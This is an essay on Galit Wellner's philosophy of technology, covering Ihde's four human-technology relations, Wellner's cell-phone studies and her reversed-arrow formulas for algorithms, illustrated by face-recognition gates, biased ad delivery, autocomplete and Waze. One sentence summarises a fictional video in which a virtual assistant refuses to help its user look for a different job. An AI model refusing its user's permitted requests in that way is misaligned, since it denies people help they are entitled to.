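# Galit Wellner on how algorithms change the user's role in human-technology relations

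## Ihde's account of human-technology relations and Wellner's work on the cell phone (1990–2015)

Galit Wellner is a philosopher of technology at Holon Institute of Technology in Israel, best known for work on cell phones and, more recently, on artificial intelligence. Wellner argues that people have long read the world through their technologies, but that machine learning changes the user's position because algorithms now also read people and select what they see. According to Wellner's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), Wellner worked in the technology industry from 1995 to 2008 before starting an academic career with a doctorate at Bar-Ilan University, completed in 2014 and supervised by Don Ihde and Lyat Friedman.

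Ihde (1934–2024), an American philosopher, founded postphenomenology, the school in which Wellner works. It grew out of phenomenology, which describes experience from the standpoint of the person who has it. Phenomenologists use the term "intentionality" to mean that experience or action is directed towards something. For example, to see is to see something. Ihde kept this idea and asked what happens to it when a person sees, hears or acts through a device. Postphenomenologists also borrow from American pragmatism a distrust of timeless essences. Rosenberger (2024), in *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*, says they specialise in closely describing how people deal with particular technologies in particular situations. They say little about "Technology" as a single force in history.

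### The formula and the four relations

Ihde's basic formula is I–technology–world. A technology stands between a person and the world and affects how each appears. Ihde distinguished four ways the three terms can combine, which he and his followers write with brackets and an arrow. The arrow stands for intentionality, so it runs from whoever is attending or acting to whatever they attend to or act on.

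In an embodiment relation, written (I–technology) → world, the technology becomes part of the perceiving body. Someone wearing eyeglasses looks at the street through the lenses and rarely notices the glasses. The brackets group the wearer with the glasses because the two work as a unit, and the arrow points from that unit to the street.

A person indoors who reads minus five on a thermometer knows that it is cold outside without feeling the cold. Ihde called this a hermeneutic relation, from the Greek word for interpretation, and wrote it as I → (technology–world). The brackets join the instrument to the weather because the person learns about the weather only through the scale, which they have to know how to read. Newspapers, television news and brain scans also involve hermeneutic relations.

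The third kind, the alterity relation, is I → technology (–world). The standard example is a cash machine. The customer answers the machine's prompts and waits for its response, dealing with it as a "quasi-other", something that resembles another person in a limited way. The brackets in this formula show that the user is no longer paying attention to the rest of the world, rather than joining terms.

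Background relations include the hum of a refrigerator or the warmth from a heating system, which shape a room without anyone paying attention to them. Authors have not settled on one notation for these relations. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course text from the University of Twente, uses human (technology / world), without an arrow. Another version keeps the arrow and is written human → (–technology–world). Wellner (2024), in *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, says the classical version puts the technology in parentheses to mark its withdrawal. All three describe the same experience, but any comparison between a new formula for background relations and "the" old one depends on which old one the author has in mind.

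A person can have several of these relations with one device within an hour. FutureLearn classifies a telephone conversation as an embodiment relation, because people speak through the phone to someone else. It classifies the notification sounds a cell phone makes while people are talking as a background relation. Reading a text message would be a hermeneutic relation. Ihde calls this openness multistability. The same artefact can have several stable uses and meanings, but it can't be used for just anything. In Rosenberger's example, a pen can be used to write or to stab.

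### What technologies direct

The arrow starts with the person in each formula that has one, but Ihde's school holds that technologies also direct attention, perception or action. Its members call this technological intentionality, without implying that the technology is conscious. An astronomer, for example, chooses where to point a telescope, but the lenses determine much of what the astronomer can then notice: a small patch of sky becomes large and detailed, the rest of the sky disappears, and sight crowds out the other senses. Ihde was interested in how an instrument opens up one kind of experience while reducing others.

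In the postphenomenological view, as FutureLearn explains it, the relation a device creates between subject and object shapes both, and neither is complete beforehand. The astronomer, for example, becomes a certain kind of observer, and the moon becomes an object with mountains. Ihde's successor Peter-Paul Verbeek extended this account in *Cyborg intentionality* (2008). He separated cases where human intentionality passes through an artefact from cases where the artefact merges with the person, and added a "composite" form, in which the artefact's own directedness adds to the human one.

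Postphenomenologists already held that telescopes and thermometers shape what their users perceive, so a news feed that does the same is one more instance. A new claim about algorithms would have to show that they direct perception to a different degree or in a different manner, or that they do something the four formulas leave out. Interpreting the user may be one such thing. No arrow in Ihde's scheme ends at the "I"; Wellner added the reversed arrow later. Even a cash machine checks its user's identity by card and code, which the alterity formula leaves out.

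### The cell phone as wall and window

Wellner came to these questions by studying the cell phone. Wellner's doctoral dissertation, *Technics and Subjectivity*, starts from the premise that tools, machines and digital technologies each produce a different kind of experience, and uses the cell phone as its example of a digital technology.

In *Wall-Window-Screen*, Wellner (2011) used Ihde's method of describing a technology's historical variations and then looking for an "invariant", a feature they share. By then, the cell phone had gone through four variations. The first centred on voice, with a one-line display for the caller's number. The second centred on text, including messages, calendar entries and short notes, and the third on multimedia, shown on a large screen. The fourth sensed its surroundings with a GPS receiver and a camera. The camera could help to translate words or identify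 faces, and one application for tourists in San Francisco overlaid century-old views on the buildings in front of them.

Wellner proposed the "wall-window" as the invariant. Her opening example is an anecdote from the sociologist Rich Ling, whose plumber arrived talking on a cell phone and began fixing the leaking faucet without a word to Ling. The phone walled the plumber off from the house while opening a window onto someone elsewhere. The window can also open onto music or a game.

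Wellner described the user's attention on two axes. The thickness of the wall measures how far the user has withdrawn from the surroundings, and the size of the window measures how much attention goes to the remote or virtual space. Most accounts of distraction use a single axis, treating attention as a fixed sum, so any attention given to the caller is taken from the room. Wellner's two axes also cover cases that do not fit this trade-off. A person deleting old text messages has a wall with no window, because they are absent from the room but not present anywhere else. Augmented reality, like the San Francisco application, combines a thin wall with an open window, because the extra information is about the street where the user is standing.

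Ingrid Richardson, who studies mobile media, doubted that there is a wall, since people always use phones among other objects and activities, and most glances at them last moments. Wellner answered that the wall varies, since a student who texts in class can be back within seconds, while a call or a game can hold someone for more than an hour. This meets the objection but makes the model less specific, because almost any degree of attention now corresponds to some thickness of wall. The model also applies well beyond phones. Wellner granted that a novel, a history lesson, a chat in a coffee shop and a carpenter's daydream all produce wall-windows. Media technologies differ in that they do so reliably, whenever someone opens the book or switches on the set. The wall-window therefore looks more like a feature of media in general than the essence of the cell phone.

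Wellner extended Ihde's embodiment relation to explain how people can read a message while walking down a street. Ihde distinguished Body One, the living and sensing body, from Body Two, the body as culture and society have formed it. In Wellner's explanation, Body One keeps track of the immediate surroundings while Body Two attends to the text. On this account, embodiment is split along with attention, although Wellner conceded that nobody can draw a clear line between the part that stays in the surroundings and the part that is drawn away.

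In the 2011 article, Wellner divides the work between phone and user in a way that bears on what she later wrote about algorithms. The phone provides the window, while the user builds the wall through posture, expression and sometimes earphones. Wellner thought this gave users some power, citing research on students and call-centre workers who partly escape the control of a teacher or boss by texting in front of them.

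The other detail is the direction in which information flows. An ordinary window lets people look both ways, but Wellner wrote that the phone's screen is mostly a one-way membrane that carries information to the user. The camera was the "relatively rare" exception, because it could show the user's room to the person at the other end. Wellner mentioned the French theorist Paul Virilio's idea of the screen as a reverse window through which others can watch us, but did not develop it. The cameras that identify faces in the article do so for the user. The article barely touches on the possibility that the phone might observe its owner, and the watcher Wellner had in mind was another person.

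### The screen as a quasi-face

Cell phone screens kept growing, although voice calls do not need a screen. By Wellner's count of Nokia handsets, the most common display grew from 84 by 48 pixels in 1997 to 240 by 320 in 2010, when the largest reached 640 by 360. The wall-window model partly explains this growth, since a bigger screen isolates the user more and shows more. In *The quasi-face of the cell phone*, Wellner (2014) offered a second explanation, which starts from the alterity relation.

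Wellner's argument borrows from Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that we encounter another person above all through the face. Martin Heidegger had made the hand the main point of contact between people and their equipment, as with a hammer. Wellner argues that the face is a better model than the hand for some contemporary devices. If Ihde is right that a technology can be a quasi-other, then the screen is its quasi-face, and this quasi-face allows the device to become a quasi-other.

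Ordinary use makes this plausible, since people look at a lit screen to see whether the phone is waiting for input, busy or about to switch off, much as they look at a face to see whether someone is listening. For Levinas, the face of another person makes an ethical demand. Wellner's "quasi-face" is instead an ontological notion, about what kind of thing the user encounters, so her argument does not require a phone to have an inner life or a moral claim on anyone. Touchscreens make the contrast between hand and face less sharp, because people press the same surface that they look at.

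Still, the change from the earlier article is considerable. A caller talks through the phone and stops noticing it, while a user who faces a screen deals with the phone itself.

### From talking to remembering

Wellner brought these studies together in a book, *A Postphenomenological Inquiry of Cell Phones* (2015). It came out in November 2015 with a 2016 copyright date, so citations give either year. The first part follows the four historical variations. The second sets out three invariants: the wall-window-screen, the quasi-face and the "memory prosthesis".

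In Wellner's account, the cell phone began as a device for communication and ended up recording what its owners see, hear, read and think. It became a prosthesis for memory, in the sense that a prosthesis takes over or extends a function of the body. The historical variations show that this change was gradual. Address books stored phone numbers, which people then stopped learning by heart. People also wrote calendar entries and short notes that they didn't send to anyone. Then the camera added pictures and video, many of which no one else will look at. For example, a driver photographs the number of a parking bay, uses the picture an hour later and forgets it.

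Much of what a cell phone stores consists of messages from its owner to the same owner at a later time. This is philosophically interesting because people usually think of writing as a way of telling somebody else something, and the telephone is an especially clear case of a device made for that purpose. Wellner's interest in writing begins with these messages to oneself, and it leads to the later idea of writing relations.

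The user in all these studies is active and fairly capable. Users read messages and maps, keep private records, and address other people or a device that stands in for a person. The phone affects how they do each of these things, as one would expect from Ihde's scheme, but the users start the activities. In 2011 Wellner called the phone "new new media" because its users help produce and select what appears on it.

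## Algorithms that read and write (2017–2018)

In two book chapters, Wellner turned from people who write on their phones to algorithms that also write. The thesis of *I-Media-World* (2017) is in its subtitle, "The Algorithmic Shift from Hermeneutic Relations to Writing Relations". The chapter appeared in *Postphenomenology and Media*, a collection that Van den Eede, Irwin and Wellner (2017) edited to apply postphenomenology's main concepts to digital media. *From Cellphones to Machine Learning* (2018) is subtitled "A Shift in the Role of the User in Algorithmic Writing". In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

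Hermeneutic relations centre on reading, which depends on a text that already exists, while Wellner's "writing relations" centre on writing, where the writer decides what there will be to read. If an algorithm does the writing, the user's role changes because the user no longer makes all of that decision.

### From communication to algorithmic writing

In the 2018 chapter, Wellner traces writing through three steps. The first two, writing to other people and writing to oneself, come from her work on the cell phone. Diaries and shopping lists are much older than phones, so the phone made writing to oneself more visible rather than starting it. The third step concerns machine learning algorithms that read, write and transmit. Wellner argues that they create a new mode of communication that no longer centres on a human.

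Alberto Romele and Enrico Terrone (2018), who edited *Towards a Philosophy of Digital Media*, the volume in which this chapter appeared, summarise "algorithmic writing" as algorithms producing texts that look as though a person had written them. They conclude that philosophers have to take the autonomy and agency of these algorithms into account. Their summary concerns how a text appears to its reader, but Wellner's third step also includes reading and transmitting, which that reader may never notice.

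In the same volume, Bruno Bachimont gives a technical reason why writing to others and writing for oneself have moved closer together. Live communication used to need no recording. Television stations broadcast pictures for about twenty years before the first video recorders came on the market. The Internet Protocol reversed this order, because it breaks a message into packets of recorded data before sending it. A digital message is therefore recorded before it is communicated, and software can process it like a private note. Romele and Terrone add that internet platforms collect and analyse such records on a massive scale to anticipate what their users will want.

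### One message, three ways

In an example that is not Wellner's, a woman writes her brother a letter to tell him that she will arrive on Friday evening. She chooses every word, the post office carries the envelope without opening it, and her brother reads the letter. Ihde's hermeneutic formula fits the brother well, since he learns his sister's plans by interpreting a text. It fits the sister less well because she is producing the text, which is some reason to want a separate account of writing.

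She then types "18:10, platform 4" into her phone, making her both the writer and the reader, a few days apart. Bachimont points out that writers have to supply extra information when their readers do not share their situation. The woman can leave most of it out because she will remember which train she meant. She still decides what to record and, at the station, what the record means, while the phone only stores and displays the note.

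On Friday she starts a message to her brother with "I'll be", and a program that has learned from her past typing to predict her next words offers "there around nine". Gmail's Smart Compose makes similar suggestions. She taps the suggestion and sends the message. The program proposed most of the words, although it drew them partly from messages she had written. Her brother can't tell which words she typed. She still has to start the message, accept, change or reject the suggestion, and decide whether to send it. She is also responsible if she arrives much later than the message said.

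This last case involves both things that Wellner attributes to algorithms. The program interprets the user when it estimates her next words from her habits, and it shapes what she perceives when it shows her one phrase and leaves out others. Either can happen without the other. A keyboard that offered every user the same common phrases would shape what they perceive without learning anything about a particular person, while a program that only recorded a user's typing habits would interpret her without changing anything on her screen.

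The example also falls short of Wellner's strongest claim. A message from a sister to a brother still centres on two people, no matter how many of the words a program suggests. Automated financial trading fits the claim better, because algorithms react to market data and place orders within milliseconds, and other algorithms react to those orders before any trader could read them. People set up these systems and gain or lose money from them, but do not take part in the individual exchanges.

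### The user, the technology and the world

Wellner modifies Ihde's I-technology-world formula to represent changes in all three terms. The "I" becomes a user whose role shifts as algorithms take on some of the writing. The title of the 2017 chapter replaces "technology" with "media". By 2018 the middle term also has to include machine learning algorithms, to which Wellner ascribes "non-human cognition". The world becomes an environment of readers, interlocutors and contexts.

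In Ihde's thermometer example, the world is the weather, which does not read or reply, but in letter writing it is the recipient, who can do both. Once algorithms also read and reply, it is no longer obvious whether they belong in the middle of the formula or at the end, with the recipient. Wellner later replaced the last two terms, making the formula I–algorithm–dataset.

Wellner has since described the user's loss more strongly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Need to Redefine Human Traits* (2024), she writes that in the age of AI the user does not freely produce meaning, because the technological system imposes it. Her example is fake news, sometimes produced by bots, which is repeated in different forms until it imposes a view of the world. The word "freely" overstates the contrast with older media, since Ihde's school never held that newspaper readers produce meaning uninfluenced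 by the newspaper. The example also supports only the claim about shaping perception, since bots can repeat a false story to millions of people without using any information about them.

### Non-human cognition

In *Unthought* (2017), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles extends cognition beyond consciousness to all forms of life, including plants and single-celled organisms, and to technical systems. This idea of "non-human cognition" is more modest than the claim that machines think. Wellner's 2018 chapter does not include Hayles in its reference list, but Wellner cites the book in articles from 2020 on. In 2024 Wellner cites it for the hypothesis that technological intentionality has grown stronger.

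Hayles defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". In *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*, a review of Hayles's book, Daniel Punday (2018) explains that interpretation depends on choice, which here means only a programmed decision between alternatives and doesn't require free will. A tree makes such a choice when it turns its leaves to the sun, but a glacier cannot choose between a shady valley and a sunny plain. Hayles therefore counts living things and many technical systems as "cognizers", but not inanimate objects or material processes.

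The program that completes the woman's message passes this test because it selects one continuation out of many, based on the words before it and on what she has written in the past. But a thermostat also selects between heating and not heating, based on the room's temperature. If a thermostat has non-human cognition, the concept alone does not distinguish machine learning from much older devices. A more useful difference is that a learning program can change its own selection rule in response to what the user does, while an ordinary thermostat keeps to the temperature somebody has set.

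Hayles distinguishes the cognition of organisms from that of computers. In *Unthought Meets the Assemblage Brain*, a published dialogue, she says that a sign needs a "someone" for whom it has meaning, and that for living things meaning begins with survival. She then stresses that computers are enormously different. Borrowing "non-human cognition" from Hayles therefore does not justify assuming that the message program has a point of view or anything at stake in the message.

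### Trace and substrate

Heather Wiltse, who also works with Ihde's concepts, had already proposed another way to divide the formula's middle term, technology, into two parts. In *Unpacking Digital Material Mediation* (2014), she argues that digital technologies mediate people's engagement with the world by making activities visible. As Wellner explains it, the "trace" is what users can grasp while they interact with the technology, such as its output, and the "substrate" faces the world and takes in input. Wiltse writes the pair as trace | substrate, with a vertical bar to show that they work together as a unified composition.

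In a fitness tracker, for instance, the step count on the display is the trace, which is all the wearer sees, and the sensor and its software are part of the substrate. The distinction is useful for digital technology because software converts movement into a number, and a manufacturer can change the calculation without changing anything the wearer can see. In a glass thermometer, much less of the process that turns temperature into a reading is hidden.

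A user can also appear at both ends of the formula. The tracker's substrate registers the wearer's own walking, and the wearer then reads the trace of it. Wiltse's division can therefore include technologies that take in data about their users, but it does not ascribe cognition to these technologies.

The division works less well for predicted text. A step count records steps that somebody has taken, but the woman has not yet written the words "there around nine." One can still call the suggestion a trace, since the user sees it and it comes from records of earlier messages. However, the division does not explain how the program gets from those records to one particular suggestion. Wellner's term "non-human cognition" names this step without explaining how it works. The two proposals are therefore compatible. *Postphenomenology and Media* opens with a chapter by Wiltse.

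### Texts that read their readers

The linguist Rodney Jones reached a similar idea through the teaching of reading and writing. He presented an early version at a congress in Rio de Janeiro in July 2017, the year of Wellner's first chapter on algorithms. In *The text is reading you*, Jones (2021) argues that research on digital texts has concentrated on their surface, such as links and images. Behind the surface, algorithms monitor what readers and writers do and change the form and content of the texts they see. Jones combines the two claims that the message example separated.

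For two years, Jones worked with university students in Hong Kong and the United Kingdom who studied how they and their friends dealt with algorithms. The students interviewed people, kept blogs and listed the algorithms in their daily lives. For each algorithm, they asked how people thought it worked, what kind of conversational partner they took it to be, and how they tried to adapt to it or trick it. The students agreed on six metaphors: the algorithm as agent, authority, adversary, communicative resource, audience and oracle.

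The "audience" metaphor comes closest to Wellner's account, since the students described it as the belief that algorithms are watching or judging them. Users have a more active role in the other metaphors. One participant enjoyed Ed Sheeran until Spotify recommended little but white men with acoustic guitars, and decided that the only remedy was to listen to Jay-Z. In Wellner's account, the user loses part of the writer's role to the algorithm, but this listener had also begun, in a sense, to write for the algorithm by choosing music partly for its effect on Spotify's recommendations.

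Such reports are good evidence of how people think about algorithms, but weaker evidence of how algorithms work. Another participant was sure that Spotify's shuffle could not be random because it had played three Taylor Swift songs in a row, but random sequences do contain runs like that. After many similar complaints, Spotify adopted a less random method that keeps songs by the same artist apart, which seemed more random to listeners.

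### Whether algorithms literally read

Jones reproduces a simplified public formula for EdgeRank, Facebook's method of ordering posts. It multiplies together the user's affinity with the source of a post, a weight for the content, and a factor that declines with time. With invented numbers, a close friend's photo from yesterday might score 0.9 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.8, and an acquaintance's new status update 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2, so the photo would appear first. The program can calculate these scores without interpreting the words of either post, and its "reading" of the user consists only of the affinity number. Jones warns that such equations grossly oversimplify the real systems, but the formula still shows that a program can use people's past behaviour to select what they see without understanding them in any ordinary sense.

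Human readers also work out what a speaker means beyond the words themselves. Jones draws on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people do this. The brother who reads "there around nine" may conclude that he should keep some dinner warm. Jones holds that algorithms draw inferences in partly very different ways, although context matters in both cases.

Current language models can summarise a letter and answer questions about it, so a description that fits EdgeRank does not cover everything software now does with text. But the claim that algorithms interpret users is about reading a letter's author, which is a different task from reading the letter. Wellner gives the example of a program that infers a user's mood from typing speed. She writes that investment banks use such systems to curb their brokers' activities when markets move drastically. The program can infer a broker's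 mood without reading what the broker types, and it can be wrong, for instance if the broker types slowly because of a sore hand.

Here, "reading" is best understood as collecting data about people, inferring something from the data and acting on the result. That is enough for Wellner's claim that algorithms interpret users, because a broker may lose access to a trade whether or not the program understands anything. A drawback of the word is that it makes the algorithm sound as if it works alone, when a bank or platform has decided which data to collect and what to do with the inferences.

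Outsiders often don't know what those decisions were. Wellner assumes that platforms consider people's search, browsing and reading histories, their IP address and device, and the preferences of their Facebook friends. She says these assumptions remain guesses until a whistleblower reveals the practice or a regulator forces the company to disclose it.

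## How Wellner revises Ihde's formulas for AI (2020–2024)

In *Material hermeneutic of digital technologies in the age of AI* (online 2020, print 2023), Wellner proposed reversing Ihde's arrow of intentionality when AI is involved, so that it points at the user instead of from the user. Her argument starts from material hermeneutics, Ihde's term for interpreting things with scientific instruments. A laboratory can date a piece of wood, for example, even though the wood has no writing on it. Wellner argues that everyday digital technologies not only help people interpret things but also produce new meanings and direct users to some meanings rather than others.

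This argument is about shaping what people perceive. Wellner's later formulas differ in whether the algorithm also interprets people.

Ihde had already allowed for movement in both directions. In the 2020 book chapter *Postphenomenology of Augmented Reality*, Wellner recalls that in 1979 Ihde called the arrow "projective" when it refers to the world and "reflective" when it describes a movement from the world. Both belong to human intentionality. Wellner's reversed arrow is a larger change because it stands for the technology's own directedness.

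### From world to dataset

In *When AI is Gender-biased* (2020), Wellner also replaced two of Ihde's three terms, producing the formula I–algorithm–dataset. "Technology" becomes "algorithm" because the software analyses data and makes decisions, and "world" becomes "dataset" because data depict the environment in which it does so. In 2024 Wellner added that the algorithm works on the assumption that its dataset accurately represents the real world. She questions this assumption in a footnote because growing parts of datasets are the output of other AI systems and so are at best statistical models of the world.

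A dataset can misrepresent the world even if people wrote all of it. Wellner cites a 2021 AlgorithmWatch investigation of French-English translation data. The data mentioned female ministers and members of parliament five times less often than their male colleagues, although women then made up two in five members of the French parliament and half of the ministers. This criticism requires comparing the data with the parliament, which has no place in the new formula. The formula represents the data available to the algorithm, but a critic of the dataset still needs Ihde's "world" as a fourth term.

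With the new terms, Wellner rewrote each of Ihde's four relations. She used the same notation in 2020 and 2024.

| Wellner's relation | Wellner's formula | Ihde's formula | Ihde's relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bodily relations | (I ← algorithm) → dataset | (I–technology) → world | Embodiment |
| Maximum opacity | I ← (algorithm–dataset) | I → (technology–world) | Hermeneutic |
| "Her" | I ← algorithm (–dataset) | I → technology (–world) | Alterity |
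| Background collection | (I ←) algorithm → dataset | I → (technology–) world | Background |

### A face at the gate

Wellner's example of algorithmic bodily relations is a border gate with face recognition. A camera photographs the traveller, and an algorithm tries to match the image with a record that contains a name or number. If it succeeds, the gate opens. Otherwise the traveller has to queue for an officer.

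Eyeglasses extend the wearer's senses, but Wellner says this system extends a digital representation of the face by adding an identifier to it. That is why the user and the algorithm are in the same brackets. Ihde wrote that people have to learn to embody a technology, but here the algorithm learns instead. The arrow on the right shows that the picture and the result go back into the dataset to improve later rounds. The system is only loosely similar to eyeglasses, because the traveller doesn't perceive anything through the gate.

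The reversed arrow here means that the algorithm interprets the user rather than selecting what the user sees. Wellner explains the arrow by the algorithm's "dominant position", because a traveller it fails to recognise cannot go through. A locked door can also stop a traveller, but it cannot tell one person from another.

An algorithm that interprets people can also misinterpret them. Wellner quotes error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, and infers that darker-skinned women will wait in line most often. The figures come from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 test of programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Matching a face with an identity is a different task. Wellner also cites a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that did examine face recognition, so her concern is reasonable, but the two percentages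 are not enough to predict who will wait at a gate.

### Maximum opacity

Wellner's formula for maximum opacity keeps Ihde's hermeneutic brackets in place and reverses only the arrow. Her main example is a social network's newsfeed, which she treats as the counterpart of newspapers and television news. A newspaper editor also selects and orders stories, but readers of the same edition get the same front page and can talk about it. A platform's algorithm can give each user a different feed based on what it has inferred about them. The arrow therefore has both meanings for a personalised feed, because the algorithm interprets users and shapes what they see.

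In another of Wellner's examples, an automatic translation program shaped what she read without interpreting her. When she typed "I am a teacher" into Google Translate, it returned the masculine Hebrew form, although most teachers in Israel are women. It did so even when she was logged in to her Google account, while the company's advertising algorithms used her gender. Part of her complaint is that the translation program ignored who she was.

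Wellner uses "opacity" in the name of this relation to mean that users can't find out how the algorithm arrived at its output. Postphenomenologists use "transparent" in a different sense, for a device that its user stops noticing, such as eyeglasses. A feed or a translation may therefore be opaque in Wellner's sense even when it is effortless to read and users take it for a neutral representation of the world, as they often do.

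Wellner gives two sources for this opacity. One is trade secrecy, which she calls "planned" because companies choose not to reveal how their algorithms work or which data they use. The other is machine learning. The program's rules come from training on a particular dataset and from its designers' explicit and implicit preferences, and even the developers do not always understand how it reaches a decision. A trade secret can leak, but there may be no explanation to reveal if the developers themselves can't explain why a user saw a particular post.

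Training also ties the algorithm to the dataset, which is Wellner's technical reason for putting both inside the brackets. In 2020 she gave two more reasons, that it makes no difference to the user which of them is at fault and that a company such as Facebook is responsible for both. She cites a February 2019 *Wired* report that Facebook treated a search for "photos of my male friends" as a typing error for "female friends" and showed women in bathing suits. The person searching cannot tell whether the fault was in the algorithm, as Facebook implied by calling it a bug, or in the data, as *Wired* implied by pointing to the sexist searches that earlier users had typed.

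The algorithm's selecting is a better reason to reverse the arrow than its opacity, which makes the selection hard to notice or dispute. Wellner writes as if opacity were enough when she says that algorithm and dataset form an obscure entity and "hence" the arrow reverses, but most people can't explain how their refrigerator works, and it isn't directed at them. *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"* (Mykhailov, 2025), which introduces the collection that includes Wellner's 2024 article, says AI differs from other technologies in degree, because it strengthens the selective effect they all have while often concealing it.

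### Who saw the job advertisements

The most detailed evidence of selection that Wellner cites comes from *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), which reports experiments on Facebook. An advertiser supplied the text and picture, chose which users were eligible to see the advertisement, and set a budget. Facebook then held an auction whenever it had space to fill. The winner depended on the bid and on Facebook's estimates of how people would respond to the advertisement and how interesting the particular user would find it.

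The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job. They made five versions of each advertisement, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no person, and ran them for 24 hours with the same eligible audience and bidding strategy. Facebook delivered the advertisements for lumber jobs to an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for the janitor jobs was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

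Facebook reported the gender of the people it reached but not their race. Ali and colleagues therefore built the audience from North Carolina's voter records, taking about 900,000 white voters from one group of regions and about 890,000 Black voters from another. They then estimated race from the region where each advertisement appeared. About a tenth of the deliveries fell outside these regions, so the racial figures are less exact than those for gender.

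Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had explained such patterns differently. They found that women saw fewer advertisements for careers in science and technology, and suggested that this was because advertisers pay more to reach women. Ali and colleagues confirmed that an advertisement's budget affects who sees it. The audience for the same advertisement was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one. But Ali and colleagues ran their job advertisements at the same time, with the same budget, for the same target audience. The advertisements faced the same competition, so competition can't explain why the lumber and janitor jobs reached such different audiences.

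Another experiment used pictures that the researchers had made almost completely transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The advertisements could be shown to any adult Facebook user in the United States, but those with hidden pictures of stereotypically masculine subjects still reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for stereotypically feminine subjects. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference between the pictures, so Facebook's software had apparently classified them itself and used the result to choose an audience.

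Wellner concludes that the bias is more likely to lie in the algorithm than in the dataset. Ali and colleagues' experiments don't show this, since Facebook estimated relevance using records of people's past behavior. They tested the effect of Facebook's delivery system against that of advertisers' choices. They also warn that other lumber advertisements may reach different audiences, and their figures apply to Facebook as it worked in 2019. Within those limits, they showed that the platform helped determine who learned of a job.

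They also explain how this differs from older media. A person who wondered which jobs employers were offering to other people could buy a different newspaper. Facebook might infer that someone has no interest in working at a lumber yard and withhold the advertisement, even if the employer wants to reach that person, and neither of them would know. A telescope also leaves most of the sky out of view, but what it leaves out doesn't depend on inferences about the astronomer using it. Wellner needs this kind of difference for the reversed arrow to add something to Ihde's account.

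### "Her" and background collection

Wellner named the revised alterity relation after *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his phone's operating system. A cash machine responds in a few fixed ways, while a chatbot replies in ordinary language. The chatbot's operator may also have designed the conversation to end in a purchase.

Wellner's most detailed example is a smaller exchange, with Gmail's Smart Compose. When users typed that they were meeting an investor the following week, the feature suggested "Do you want to meet him?", never "her". Google explained that most investors are men. Wellner objects that the emails go back into the system as further examples, which reinforces "him" even if the number of female investors rises. To deal with the problem, Google stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns. Wellner thinks this changed only the output,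 and she asks why the program couldn't offer several options.

In this case the arrow means that the algorithm shapes what the user sees. Smart Compose could produce "him" from the typed sentence and general statistics, without information about the writer. The assumption in "him" was about the investor, who doesn't appear in the formula. An assistant that learns its user's habits, or a sales chatbot that adapts to a customer, would also interpret the user, so "Her" relations can involve shaping what the user sees, interpreting the user, or both.

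In background collection, the user takes the place of the refrigerator or the heating system in Ihde's version. When a company's algorithm analyses someone's browsing history, the company is interested in the data and hardly in the person, so Wellner puts the "I" in brackets together with its arrow. Here the arrow means that the algorithm interprets the user. The analysis doesn't shape what the user sees until somebody acts on the result, for instance by choosing an advertisement, and then the formula for maximum opacity fits better. The four formulas therefore describe what a system is doing at a given moment rather than four kinds of system.

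Another of Wellner's examples, medical algorithms that use large collections of X-rays to diagnose cancer, does not always fit even this reading. A program can be trained on a patient's old scan without inferring anything about that patient. The arrow would then stand for the use of someone's data, which neither interprets people nor shapes what they perceive.

### Relegation and the passive subject

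Wellner calls the user's position in these relations "relegation". Dylan Wittkower suggested the word to her, and she introduced it in *Postphenomenology of Augmented Reality*. Relegation is an extreme form of delegation, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour had described using the example of people delegating the closing of a door to a mechanical device. In relegation, the person is still involved, but the algorithm "downgrades" human intentionality to an inferior position. In 2024 Wellner defined it as a kind of delegation "that is imposed on the end user".

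The main example in the 2020 chapter is Keiichi Matsuda's six-minute fictional video *Hyper-Reality*, in which digital layers cover almost everything a woman called Juliana sees, and her virtual assistant refuses to help her look for a different job. Wellner also discusses the navigation app Waze. During a flood in Tel Aviv, the police closed the Ayalon highway, and Waze directed drivers to it because its data showed an empty road. She adds that some drivers obey the app even when it sends them in loops.

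Wellner, by contrast, asks Waze for alternatives, avoids toll roads or picks a scenic route, and decides each time whether to accept a detour. She classes this as Verbeek's composite intentionality, in which human and technological directedness work together. The same app can thus relegate one driver and not another, depending on how much each leaves to it. This fits poorly with the later definition, because nobody imposed the loops on a driver who could have turned off the app.

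A more general worry is that the reversed arrow leaves the user with nothing to do. Wellner takes the phrase "passive subject" from Jesper Aagaard's essay *The Passive Subject* (Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, 2021), which begins with the experience of suddenly "finding" oneself in the midst of digital distraction. The phrase seems to suit Wellner's notation, since none of her four formulas has an arrow that starts from the user alone.

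Wellner replies that the reversed arrow represents a new balance, in which the technology's intentionality has become stronger, and does not necessarily make the user passive. She then says that the end user "cannot resist", and that whether the user is passive or active is therefore not relevant. This is a change from the 2020 chapter, where she described the relegated human as "only" a passive participant.

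Wellner's example of autocomplete contradicts the claim that users cannot resist. WhatsApp often suggested replacing the feminine form of a Hebrew word with the masculine, although both were correct. According to Wellner, a woman had to insist on the feminine form and actively reject the suggestion. She could resist successfully, but she could not decide which form the program would propose, so she had to keep correcting it. Wellner also writes that human and technological intentionality can work together, but a formula whose only arrow points at the user cannot show a user rejecting a suggestion. Adding a second arrow, from the user to the algorithm, would show this resistance.

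The claim is more convincing where users have no suggestion to reject. A traveller can't overrule the gate, and a newsfeed user can skip a post but can't object to the absence of one she has never heard of. Job applicants whose CVs go through a screening program can, as Wellner puts it, opt out and remain unemployed, or look for the few employers who still have people sort CVs. Users' ability to resist thus depends on whether they can see what the algorithm has done and act before it affects them.

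Wellner's better reply to the worry about passivity is that even "active subjects" can suffer from a biased system. This can be true even if resistance is possible. Someone who sends out fifty job applications is hardly passive, but a program may reject all of them for a reason the applicant never learns.

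## Objections to Wellner's account and writing with generative AI (to 2026)

### Power and the people behind the algorithm

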